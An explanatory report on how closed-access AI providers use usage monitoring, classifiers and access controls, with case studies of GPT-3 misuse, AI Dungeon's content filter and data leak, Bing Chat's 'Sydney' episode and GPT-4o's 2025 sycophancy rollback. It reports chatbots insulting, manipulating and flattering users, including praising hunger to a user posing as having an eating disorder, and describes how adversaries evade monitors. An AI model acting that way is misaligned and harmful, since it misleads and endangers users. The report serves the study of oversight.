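# How closed-access AI providers use monitoring to improve models and control misuse, and where that control fails

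## What a provider sees and can do when its model runs on its own servers

Most people who use a large AI model never receive a copy of it. They type into a website or an app, which sends their text to servers that the provider controls and returns the model's reply. The provider is the company that runs the model and decides who may use it. This form of release is called closed access. OpenAI uses it for the main models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic uses it for its Claude models. Other firms build such models into their own products through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests to a provider's model.

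Every request to the model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can use software or human reviewers to analyse real requests and replies after release. This usage monitoring can help the provider find and fix the model's failures, and identify and stop people who misuse it. How well it serves either purpose depends on what the provider records, how long it keeps the records and what it is allowed to do with them.

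### Closed access and open weights

When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the model's numerical parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of access levels. At one end, outsiders have no access to the model. The next levels are API access (its example is Claude 4) and API access with fine-tuning, meaning further training for a customer's own needs (GPT-5). At the other end, anyone can download the weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1).

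A provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace a faulty version with an earlier one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show this. After an April 2025 update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter users excessively, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from the sharing site Hugging Face, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

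A developer can ship safety filters with an open model, but whoever runs the model can switch them off or retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have modified to stop them refusing. The developer also cannot log how the model is used, because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, no central point remains from which to observe use. The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from abuse of comparable closed models, modified versions that people host publicly, and warnings shared between organisations, so some knowledge of how open models are misused is extrapolated from closed ones.

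Open release also has advantages. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against it for the most capable systems, but credits open weights with private local use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers. Some monitoring also remains possible, since a company that hosts an open model for customers can log their requests, though a customer who dislikes this can use the same model elsewhere.

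### The case for structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) made the case for keeping models on the developer's servers before ChatGPT was released. It starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Publishing only part of the file does not separate good uses from bad ones. For example, the makers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive output and released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text unless they found a substitute for that code online, and then they could use the model without restriction. Published information can also be passed on and can't be taken back. A developer avoids these problems by letting people use the model without giving them the file.

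Structured access in Shevlane's sense needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the software or the procedures around it. For example, a developer who wants to prevent medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who plan to diagnose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting round these limits by retraining the model or building their own version. Even when the weights are secure, users can still make a rough copy through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Shevlane suggests quotas on the number of queries to counter this.

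He considered the objection that all this gives power to developers, who have a commercial interest in selling access and may answer to nobody for their decisions. He replied that governments can regulate access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. He also argued that open release lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, so it is "democratic" only in the sense that many people have it. Finally, he argued that wide availability often helps those who are already powerful, since an employee, for example, cannot turn a worker-surveillance system on the boss.

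The appeal to regulation works only where the regulation exists, and Shevlane concedes that until then the developer holds the power in practice. The argument about freedom is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the value of that freedom to the person who has it. Someone with a downloaded model cannot govern how other people use the model, but no company can cut off that person's access.

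The public also mostly has to rely on the provider's word for what its usage logs contain. Shevlane wanted approved researchers to examine closed models at arm's length, and *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends standard protocols for such programmes but warns that they could entrench inequalities among researchers if only some get access. These programmes let researchers study the model, but do not by themselves let them see the usage logs.

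### The path of one request

Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot for a script that finds which computers on a list still run an outdated mail program. Both system administrators and people who break into systems need such scripts.

The provider's software first checks that the account exists and is in good standing, and that the customer has paid. At this point the provider has identity data, such as an e-mail address, a phone number and payment details, and metadata, which is information about a request other than its words, such as its time and size. OpenAI groups account, billing and usage information under "system data" and keeps it apart from customer content. Identity data may not establish who the customer is. For example, OpenAI lets one phone number verify the first API key of up to three accounts, according to its help pages, which slows down a person who wants many accounts but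 does not identify them.

A classifier, a smaller automated system, then labels the request. On Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business AWS sells models from many developers, a classifier assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence, according to the June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The provider sets a threshold above which it blocks the request or treats it differently. The mail-program script might get a middling score for cyber misuse. A low threshold would stop more intruders, but it would also stop more administrators through false positives, which are harmless requests that the classifier flags as harmful.

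If the request gets through, the model answers or declines. A classifier then labels the reply too, since an innocent-looking request can draw a harmful answer. The model does not learn from the exchange. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or replies. The provider can therefore learn from the exchange only through records kept outside the model.

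The provider logs the exchange. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs for API customers may hold prompts, replies and classifier outputs for up to 30 days by default. Logs link content and metadata to an identity, because a provider can enforce its rules only if it can trace a conversation to an account.

Software can later search the log for patterns across requests. One script does not prove misuse, but forty related requests, each aimed at a different weak point of the same company, are more suspicious. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) justifies looking beyond single interactions on the grounds that people probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or pass off threats as routine research. The method needs a baseline of normal use for comparison. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring* notes that this baseline may not capture the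 variety of legitimate use, and that a skilled adversary can blend in with ordinary traffic.

Human review comes last and covers little of the traffic. When Microsoft's system detects signs of abuse, it selects a sample of the customer's prompts and replies. Automated tools, including language models, review the sample first, and staff follow if necessary. Staff can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and they need a manager's approval. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to read consumer content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters, and, unless the user has opted out, to improve models.

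Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside intelligence partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse, along with its own detection tools. The company's investigators then work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was.

### When another company stands in between

When a travel firm builds a chatbot on a provider's API, the firm knows its own customers. The provider sees the text of their questions, but the account it can look up belongs to the firm. OpenAI's definition of system data covers profiles of people who use its services directly, such as the firm's staff but not its customers. Shevlane pointed out that the provider can still notice when an application drifts from the purpose its makers declared. To act against one abusive traveller, however, the provider needs the firm's help or must restrict the whole firm.

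When a cloud company sells the model, the developer may not be able to see even the text. Microsoft states that prompts and replies on its service are not available to OpenAI, and that Microsoft employees do any human review. AWS has similar arrangements that vary by model. According to the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, but not the gpt-oss models, for up to 30 days for automated analysis. It keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag, but Anthropic does not receive the traffic. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses, according to its *Data retention*.

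So the developer, which knows the model best, may know the least about how a given customer uses it. In June 2026 AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers, without the underlying text. These metrics can show a developer that something is happening, but little about what it is. When the same person uses a model through several sellers, no single company sees all of that use.

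### From a refused answer to a withdrawn model

Once a provider has found a problem, it can respond in roughly eight ways, from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Refusal. The model or a filter declines one request. The user keeps the account and can ask for something else.
2. An answer by a weaker model. The provider passes a doubtful request to a less capable model, so that an administrator still gets some help and an intruder gets less.
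3. A rate limit. The provider caps the number of requests in a given period. This also hinders distillation, which takes a great many replies.
4. An identity check. The provider asks who the customer is or what the work is for. AWS sends such questions to the account's e-mail address and may suspend a customer who does not reply.
5. A ban. The provider closes the account. The person behind it may open another.
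6. A change to the model or its safeguards. The provider retrains the model, rewrites its standing instructions or adjusts a classifier. Anthropic feeds the findings of its investigators into its classifiers and policies in this way.
7. Rollback. The provider replaces the released version with an earlier one. Users lose the improvements along with the fault.
8. Withdrawal. The provider switches off a capability or the whole model, and every product that depends on it has to find a substitute.

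Refusals and rate limits can take effect within seconds and without human involvement. People usually decide whether to change or withdraw a model, because they have to weigh the harm against the interests of everyone who uses it properly. A measure's severity for the customer is a poor guide to its effect. A ban may delay a determined abuser by only an afternoon, while a small change to a classifier applies to every account at once. None of the eight measures can take back a reply that somebody has already received.

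### Two purposes, two sets of permissions

A promise not to train on a customer's data is not a promise not to look at it. Providers treat the improvement of models and the control of misuse as separate purposes, and they ask for different permissions. OpenAI sets out its terms in *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and Anthropic in *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*. In late 2026 the defaults were these:

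| Service | Use for training | Ordinary storage | Longer storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI, API | No, unless the customer opts in | Abuse logs for up to 30 days | If the law requires it, or to protect the service or others from harm |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude | Depends on the user's setting | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years, de-identified, in training data if the user allows training | Flagged chats up to 2 years, their classifier scores up to 7 |
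| Anthropic, API | No, unless the customer allows it or sends feedback | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, its classifier scores up to 7 |

According to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in, but a 2025 change to its terms allowed it to do so unless they opted out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude after that date.

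Monitoring to improve models and monitoring to control misuse partly overlap. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic lists both conversations that users have agreed to share and conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy as sources of training data. Opting out of training also does not end monitoring. OpenAI does not train on "temporary" chats but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In 2025, a court order led OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reported.

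Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests and replies after processing them. Even then, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and Anthropic keeps classifier results and may store content when needed to combat misuse. In 2026, the two companies disagreed over whether such agreements should extend to the most capable models (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

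Under these terms, providers train on consumer conversations by default or when a setting allows it, but on business conversations only by exception. A provider therefore improves its models mostly with conversations from its own app. If a fault appears only in other companies' products, the provider is more likely to learn about it from a complaint.

### Why testing before release differs from use

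Before releasing a model, providers evaluate it with benchmarks, hired testers or trial users. This pre-deployment testing catches many faults, but it differs from real use in ways that more effort only partly removes.

Testing can miss faults that appear in real use, most obviously because it covers fewer conversations. A fault that appears once in a million conversations will probably not appear in ten thousand test conversations. Tests also tend to be shorter. A typical benchmark item is one question with one answer, while a user may return to the same conversation for weeks, and the model's earlier replies become part of the text from which it produces the next one. Some faults appear only after enough of this text has built up.

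Testers also choose their prompts with known dangers in mind. A team that worries about weapons will write questions about weapons, but it can't write a test for a use that nobody has imagined. The provider knows the testers and often pays them, and they are only playing a role. A tester who plays a person in despair will not act on the reply, and one who plays a fraudster has no money to gain and no reason to come back under another name after a ban.

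Even a thorough test may also reveal little about a model's impact several months later. Shevlane observed that a technology's impact depends on things that change after its release, such as the other tools available and people's inclination to misuse it. Casper and colleagues recommend that developers of open models begin with partial access, so that they can watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. A closed-access provider can keep access partial, and widen or narrow it, for as long as the model runs. The drawback is that ordinary users are often the first to encounter an unforeseen fault.

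## Uses that testing of GPT-3 and Bing Chat did not foresee

GPT-3 and Bing Chat went to a limited group of users before general release, and those users did things their providers were not ready for. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020 and learned over the next two years what people wanted from it. Microsoft opened Bing Chat in February 2023 and had to restrict it ten days later.

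### Why OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so people can use it for almost any task that involves writing. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, for fear of misuse. It did not release GPT-3's weights but offered access through an API, which began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

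OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Sales would help pay for its research. The models were also so large and costly to run that only big companies could have used published weights, while smaller firms could afford an API. Finally, OpenAI could not predict what people would do with the models, so it thought it safer to start with few users and add more over time than to publish a model it could not restrict if harmful uses appeared. The commercial and safety reasons both favoured an API, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more to OpenAI.

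Developers with access still needed OpenAI's approval before their applications could go live. In this "production review", OpenAI considered whether it currently supported the proposed use, how open-ended and risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users would be. It paid particular attention to open-endedness. An application that lets anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt is easier to misuse than one that performs a single fixed task. Developers could reduce the risk by having a person check the output, filtering content, or limiting who could use the application, how long its texts could be or which topics it covered. OpenAI said it would cut off applications that caused harm, such as harassment, deception or spam, and those with too few safeguards against misuse by their users.

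When OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, it reported that it had received tens of thousands of applications for API access by 22 September 2020. By reviewing these applications, OpenAI could learn what developers intended to build and for whom, but not what those users would type.

### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it found

OpenAI had been studying the malicious use of AI since 2018 and was especially concerned about influence operations, in which a government or other group spreads misleading content to sway public opinion. It designed its first usage rules and detection systems mainly to address misleading political text from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code.

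OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples are spam that promoted dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had failed to anticipate some of these uses, and had anticipated others but not expected them to be so common. Spam was probably one of the uses it anticipated, since OpenAI had already listed it in 2020 as a reason to end a customer's access. How common a misuse will be is hard to estimate before anyone has used the product.

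OpenAI had expected propagandists to generate long misleading articles, because people had written such articles by hand in earlier influence operations. It therefore capped the length of the text that GPT-3 could return. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing and found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. OpenAI came to think that short texts amplifying misleading content, or drawing more engagement to it, might be the greater risk.

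Existing benchmarks had not prepared OpenAI for these uses. Academic datasets often used multiple-choice questions, whereas customers used GPT-3 to write free text, and the prompts in the datasets differed in style from those of real users. Some datasets measured a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". To control misuse, OpenAI built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also improved later models by using these classifiers to remove such material from their training data.

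OpenAI concluded from its own evidence that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. It published no breakdown of the hundreds of actors, so outsiders can't tell how many ran influence operations and how many sold pills. The count also includes only the people OpenAI caught. A racist role-play is easy to recognise from its text, but a competent propagandist asks for paragraphs that look like ordinary political writing. This may explain some of the difference between the misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it saw. At the end of the post, OpenAI asked what kinds of incidents it might still be failing to detect.

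### Sexual content in AI Dungeon

OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to act on misuse where it had no clear policy. It did not name a case, but a 2021 dispute over one of its customers, Latitude, fits the description. Latitude is a start-up in Utah that makes AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. The player types an action and the model writes what happens next, so the game is about as open-ended as an application can be.

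Latitude began using GPT-3 in its game AI Dungeon in 2020. Shortly afterwards, according to TechSpot (2021), Latitude's founder, Nick Walton, noticed that the game was producing stories with sexual situations involving children. In Latitude's own account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company became aware in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and started talks with OpenAI. If TechSpot's report is right, the first warning came months before either company acted on it. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, described the same discovery in a 2025 New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*. He recalled an analysis that classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as openly sexual, with the sexual content sometimes started by the player and sometimes by the model.

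OpenAI changed its content policy to forbid depictions of the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude agreed with the rule, but enforcing it was difficult. By Latitude's account, OpenAI let it choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary elements of adventure stories, such as fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would otherwise cut off its access, so it rushed to build its own filter.

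The filter went live in April 2021 without any announcement, as Latitude admitted in a statement that Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quoted. Players complained about several things at once:

- The filter produced many false positives, so even players who accepted the rule had trouble writing harmless stories. The software also banned accounts automatically, some of them by mistake.
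- Latitude's staff read stories that players had thought were private. Latitude says that it had to do this to comply with OpenAI's policy.
- Some players feared that the rules would spread. One of them, whom Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* quoted, accepted a ban on underage content but expected Latitude to keep extending its enforcement.

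Players also found part of the cause, which was unsafe material in the stories Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but unsafe content kept appearing, and the company concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had learned from such material too. Latitude had an interest in sharing the blame, but OpenAI conceded in its 2022 post that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic training data less strictly than it might have. The filter and the bans therefore treated what was partly a fault in the model as misuse by customers, and some players lost their accounts over text that the model wrote.

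A leak then made the privacy complaint more serious. On 27 May 2021 Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* attributes the leak to a contractor who labelled text for OpenAI, through two intermediary companies, to help it detect sexual content involving children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor claimed to have information that could identify one player, but nobody published it. Developers train classifiers on examples that people have labelled, so somebody had to read real stories before software could, and the players had no say in who read them.

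In August 2021 Latitude stopped the manual review and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reported that when a player's input set off OpenAI's filter, Latitude would answer with its own models and no longer block the player. This spared players many of the false positives. It also meant that OpenAI stopped serving the unwanted requests, while players could continue their stories on Latitude's models. Latitude later changed its main provider.

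### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft designed Bing Chat and served its users directly, without another company in between. The product combined Microsoft's search engine with a new OpenAI model to answer questions, hold conversations and write texts. Microsoft demonstrated it on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group, which within a week included people in more than 169 countries. In April, Microsoft (2023) stated that before release it had used state-of-the-art methods to identify, measure and reduce potential harms. It had not, however, limited the length of conversations.

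Strange replies from Bing Chat soon appeared on social media. In one screenshot, which Fortune (2023) reported but did not verify, a user asked when the new Avatar film was showing in Blackpool. Bing answered that the film was not out yet because its release date, 16 December 2022, was in the future, but the same reply gave the current date as 12 February 2023. As the argument went on, Bing told the user, "You have not been a good user."

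On the evening of 14 February Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing for about two hours. He explained in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that he had seen other people's screenshots and wanted to know what the system would produce. In the transcript, which runs to about 10,000 words, the chatbot said its name was Sydney, said it loved Roose and insisted that he was not happily married. He later wrote that this persona emerged in long conversations when he steered away from search and towards personal topics.

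Microsoft responded the next day with *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing. It reported that users had given a thumbs up to 71 per cent of the AI-powered answers they rated. It acknowledged that people were also using the chat for general discovery of the world and for "social entertainment", a use that it "didn't fully envision". In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or reply in a tone Microsoft had not intended.

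Microsoft suggested two causes. In a very long session, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to match the tone of the user's messages, so a hostile or intimate question drew a similar reply. These effects can reinforce each other as the conversation continues. Microsoft thought most people would never encounter the problem, since it took a lot of prompting. This account fits Roose's conversation well but the Avatar exchange badly, because that user had only wanted to see a film.

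### The caps and how Microsoft loosened them

On 17 February, in another post under the same title, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 turns per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier text. The limits ended sessions before the point where problems had usually begun, without changing the model.

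Microsoft justified the cap with figures from its logs. The vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns, and only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1 per cent figure probably understates how many conversations were at risk, because Microsoft had reported trouble from about 15 turns, and 50 messages make 25 turns even if questions and replies are counted separately. Microsoft did not publish the share of conversations between those two lengths. Even 1 per cent is a lot of conversations for a popular service.

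Users complained that chats were too short, and Microsoft began to loosen the cap within four days. On 24 February it doubled the original daily limit (Neowin, *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*, 2023). It raised the limits again in March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023) and in June (Okemwa, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

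| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No cap | No cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Before 25 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

In the meantime, Microsoft had Bing decline to continue a conversation when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. It also announced a setting that gave users some control over tone by letting them choose between more precise and more creative replies. In early May it ended the waiting list and opened the preview to anyone with a Microsoft account. That same week, OnMSFT's *Bing Chat is still showing its ‘rude personality’ even with restrictions* (2023) described a new complaint from a user, so the restrictions had not removed the behaviour altogether.

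By September the cap had little to do with the original fault. According to OnMSFT, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the service, wrote that "nobody hits 30" and that the limit now served mostly to slow down bots and remind people to change the topic, but he gave no numbers to support this.

Because Microsoft ran the model, it could impose the first cap on every user three days after Roose's conversation and then relax it in steps.

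### The complaint from India

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". A week later, it emerged that a user had apparently found them in November 2022.

On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." It also told Gupta that it neither needed nor wanted feedback (Willison, 2023). Fortune could not confirm the replies, but they resembled those that Roose and others received (Mollman, 2023). Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic and found the complaint, said that the Microsoft representative who answered it had no idea what was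 going on.

Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it began testing in India in late 2020, using earlier models. It said that what it learned had informed the new Bing, but did not comment on Gupta's exchange. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, at first thought the thread was a hoax because he couldn't believe that Microsoft had known of such behaviour in November and launched anyway.

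The thread makes it hard to call the failure unforeseeable, because an earlier version of the model had apparently shown the same behaviour to an ordinary user about eleven weeks before the launch. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* also mentions other complaints from before the launch about replies that went wrong in long conversations. The thread doesn't prove that Microsoft knew, however. The people who decided on the launch may never have seen this complaint among the many that Microsoft receives, or they could have believed that later changes to the model had fixed the fault.

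Microsoft also had reason to look for such behaviour because in 2016 it had withdrawn Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, after users drew racist and sexist messages from it. Scott described that episode as a turning point for the company. On 21 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that long and intricate sessions were not something it would "typically find with internal testing". That reflects how Microsoft tested, since Roose needed only two hours and no special tools, and a paid tester could have done the same.

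On this evidence, Microsoft probably overlooked the failure. Real use had already exposed it during the trial in India, but the report went no further than a support forum. Scott may still be right that laboratory testing would have missed it, because the trial was not a laboratory test.

### A new purpose or a longer conversation

OpenAI mainly failed to foresee what people would use GPT-3 for, while Microsoft expected people to chat with Bing but did not foresee how long they would continue. The distinction is not perfectly clear, because Microsoft also said it had not fully envisioned entertainment as a use of chat, and OpenAI knew from the start that open-ended applications carried more risk. Still, the difference affects what a provider can do before and after release.

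Before release, a provider can test how a model handles long conversations by continuing its existing test conversations for another twenty or fifty turns. This takes time and money but no insight into what users want. Long conversations remained a problem after Bing Chat, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some of ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in them. A provider can't test for unforeseen purposes just by extending its existing tests. OpenAI learned about medical spam only after people had sent it.

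After release, conversation length is again easier to control than purpose. Software can count turns perfectly without reading the text, so a provider can cap them without accusing anyone or invading their privacy, although the cap inconveniences everyone who wants a long conversation. To restrict a purpose, the provider has to judge what a text means. In AI Dungeon, that led to false positives, wrongful bans and strangers reading users' private stories.

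### Who bears the cost of a public test

After Bing Chat's first week, Microsoft argued that the only way to improve a product so different from earlier ones was to have people use it, and that this "can't be done solely in the lab". On 21 February, it said it was running an open test with a limited group to find atypical uses. Yusuf Mehdi, a senior executive, said the company did not regret the release, because laboratory tests can find only so much, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023).

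Critics replied that the public was doing Microsoft's testing for it. AI News saw a solid argument that Bing was not ready for such a broad public test, and Roose wrote that it was "not ready for human contact", as quoted in Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing* (2023). Such a test improves the provider's product but exposes users to faulty replies. A columnist who sets out to provoke a chatbot can cope with a declaration of love, but Microsoft could not know which other users would receive one, or in what state of mind.

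Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) took a milder view. It argued that Microsoft had clearly marked the product as a beta, and that the wild conversations and comically wrong answers did not seem to have caused any harm. That was a fair reading after one week, though press reports were unlikely to reveal harm to people who told nobody about it. The point about the beta label is stronger, because people had joined a waiting list for Bing and knew that it was unfinished. AI Dungeon's players had not consented to anything comparable when Latitude tested its filter on them without notice, or when OpenAI passed their stories to contractors.

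The number of people a public test needs depends on what the provider is looking for. Finding rare or unexpected purposes takes many users with different motives, and OpenAI's experience supports Microsoft's argument on this point. OpenAI limited the risk by starting with a private beta and trying riskier uses with a few customers. It ended its waiting list only once it had more confidence in its ability to detect misuse. A provider needs a much smaller group, willing to keep talking, to find out what happens after the fifteenth question, and Microsoft could have hired such a group before it invited people from 169 countries.

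## How user feedback made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on real users before general release. Microsoft had argued that only real users could show it what was wrong with Bing Chat, but these users liked the update. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with, flattered or validated users too much. OpenAI had used people's ratings of replies to train the update, so their approval was probably part of the cause.

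### From release to rollback

The dates come mainly from the longer of two accounts that the company published, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began to release the update.
- Friday 25 April: The release was complete. OpenAI expected a subtle change and published little about it.
- Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April: Staff watched early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly.
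- Monday 28 April: OpenAI began to restore the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
- Tuesday 29 April: The company announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter account.
- Friday 2 May: The longer account followed.

Users had complained as soon as they got the update, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. When one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, ChatGPT wrote lines praising hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!* OpenAI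 acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI made a first correction about two days after the release was complete, and the full one after about four. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people probably talked to the faulty version. The first correction was a change to the system prompt. Such changes are easy to make but affect replies less than further training does, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

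The rollback did not completely remove the fault. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The March version remained the default for months.

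### How ratings entered the training

OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several weighted reward signals. These reflect, for example, whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) and whether users like it.

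For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. The signal is useful because a thumbs down often points to a real mistake. But a thumbs up shows only that a user liked the reply, and people sometimes prefer agreement to a correct answer.

An invented example shows how such a signal can tip the balance. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give either of two replies, which the scoring system rates from 0 to 1:

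| Reply | Quality | User approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Let *w* be approval's share of the total weight. The honest reply then scores 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, or 0.8 − 0.3*w*, and the flattering reply scores 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*, or 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is one third. If approval carries a quarter of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.725 to 0.675. If it carries 40 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

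This can happen even if nobody raises the weight on approval. Suppose quality counts three times as much as approval, so approval has a quarter of the total weight. If another change to training halves the influence of quality, approval's share rises to 40 per cent and the flattering reply receives the higher score.

According to OpenAI, the April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes involving user feedback, fresher data and memory, which carries information from one ChatGPT conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

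OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no weights or experiments to support it, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a firmer internal finding. The teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. In its first account, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback. That fits the way people rate replies, since a user can click thumbs up seconds after reading advice, before finding out whether it was any good.

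### What the checks before release measured

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it, including offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. These covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could hardly claim that the problem was unforeseeable, because its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

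The safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on direct harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes questions such as those about suicide or health. A person who wants an opinion on a business plan is not malicious, and an answer can flatter them without containing anything the rules forbid.

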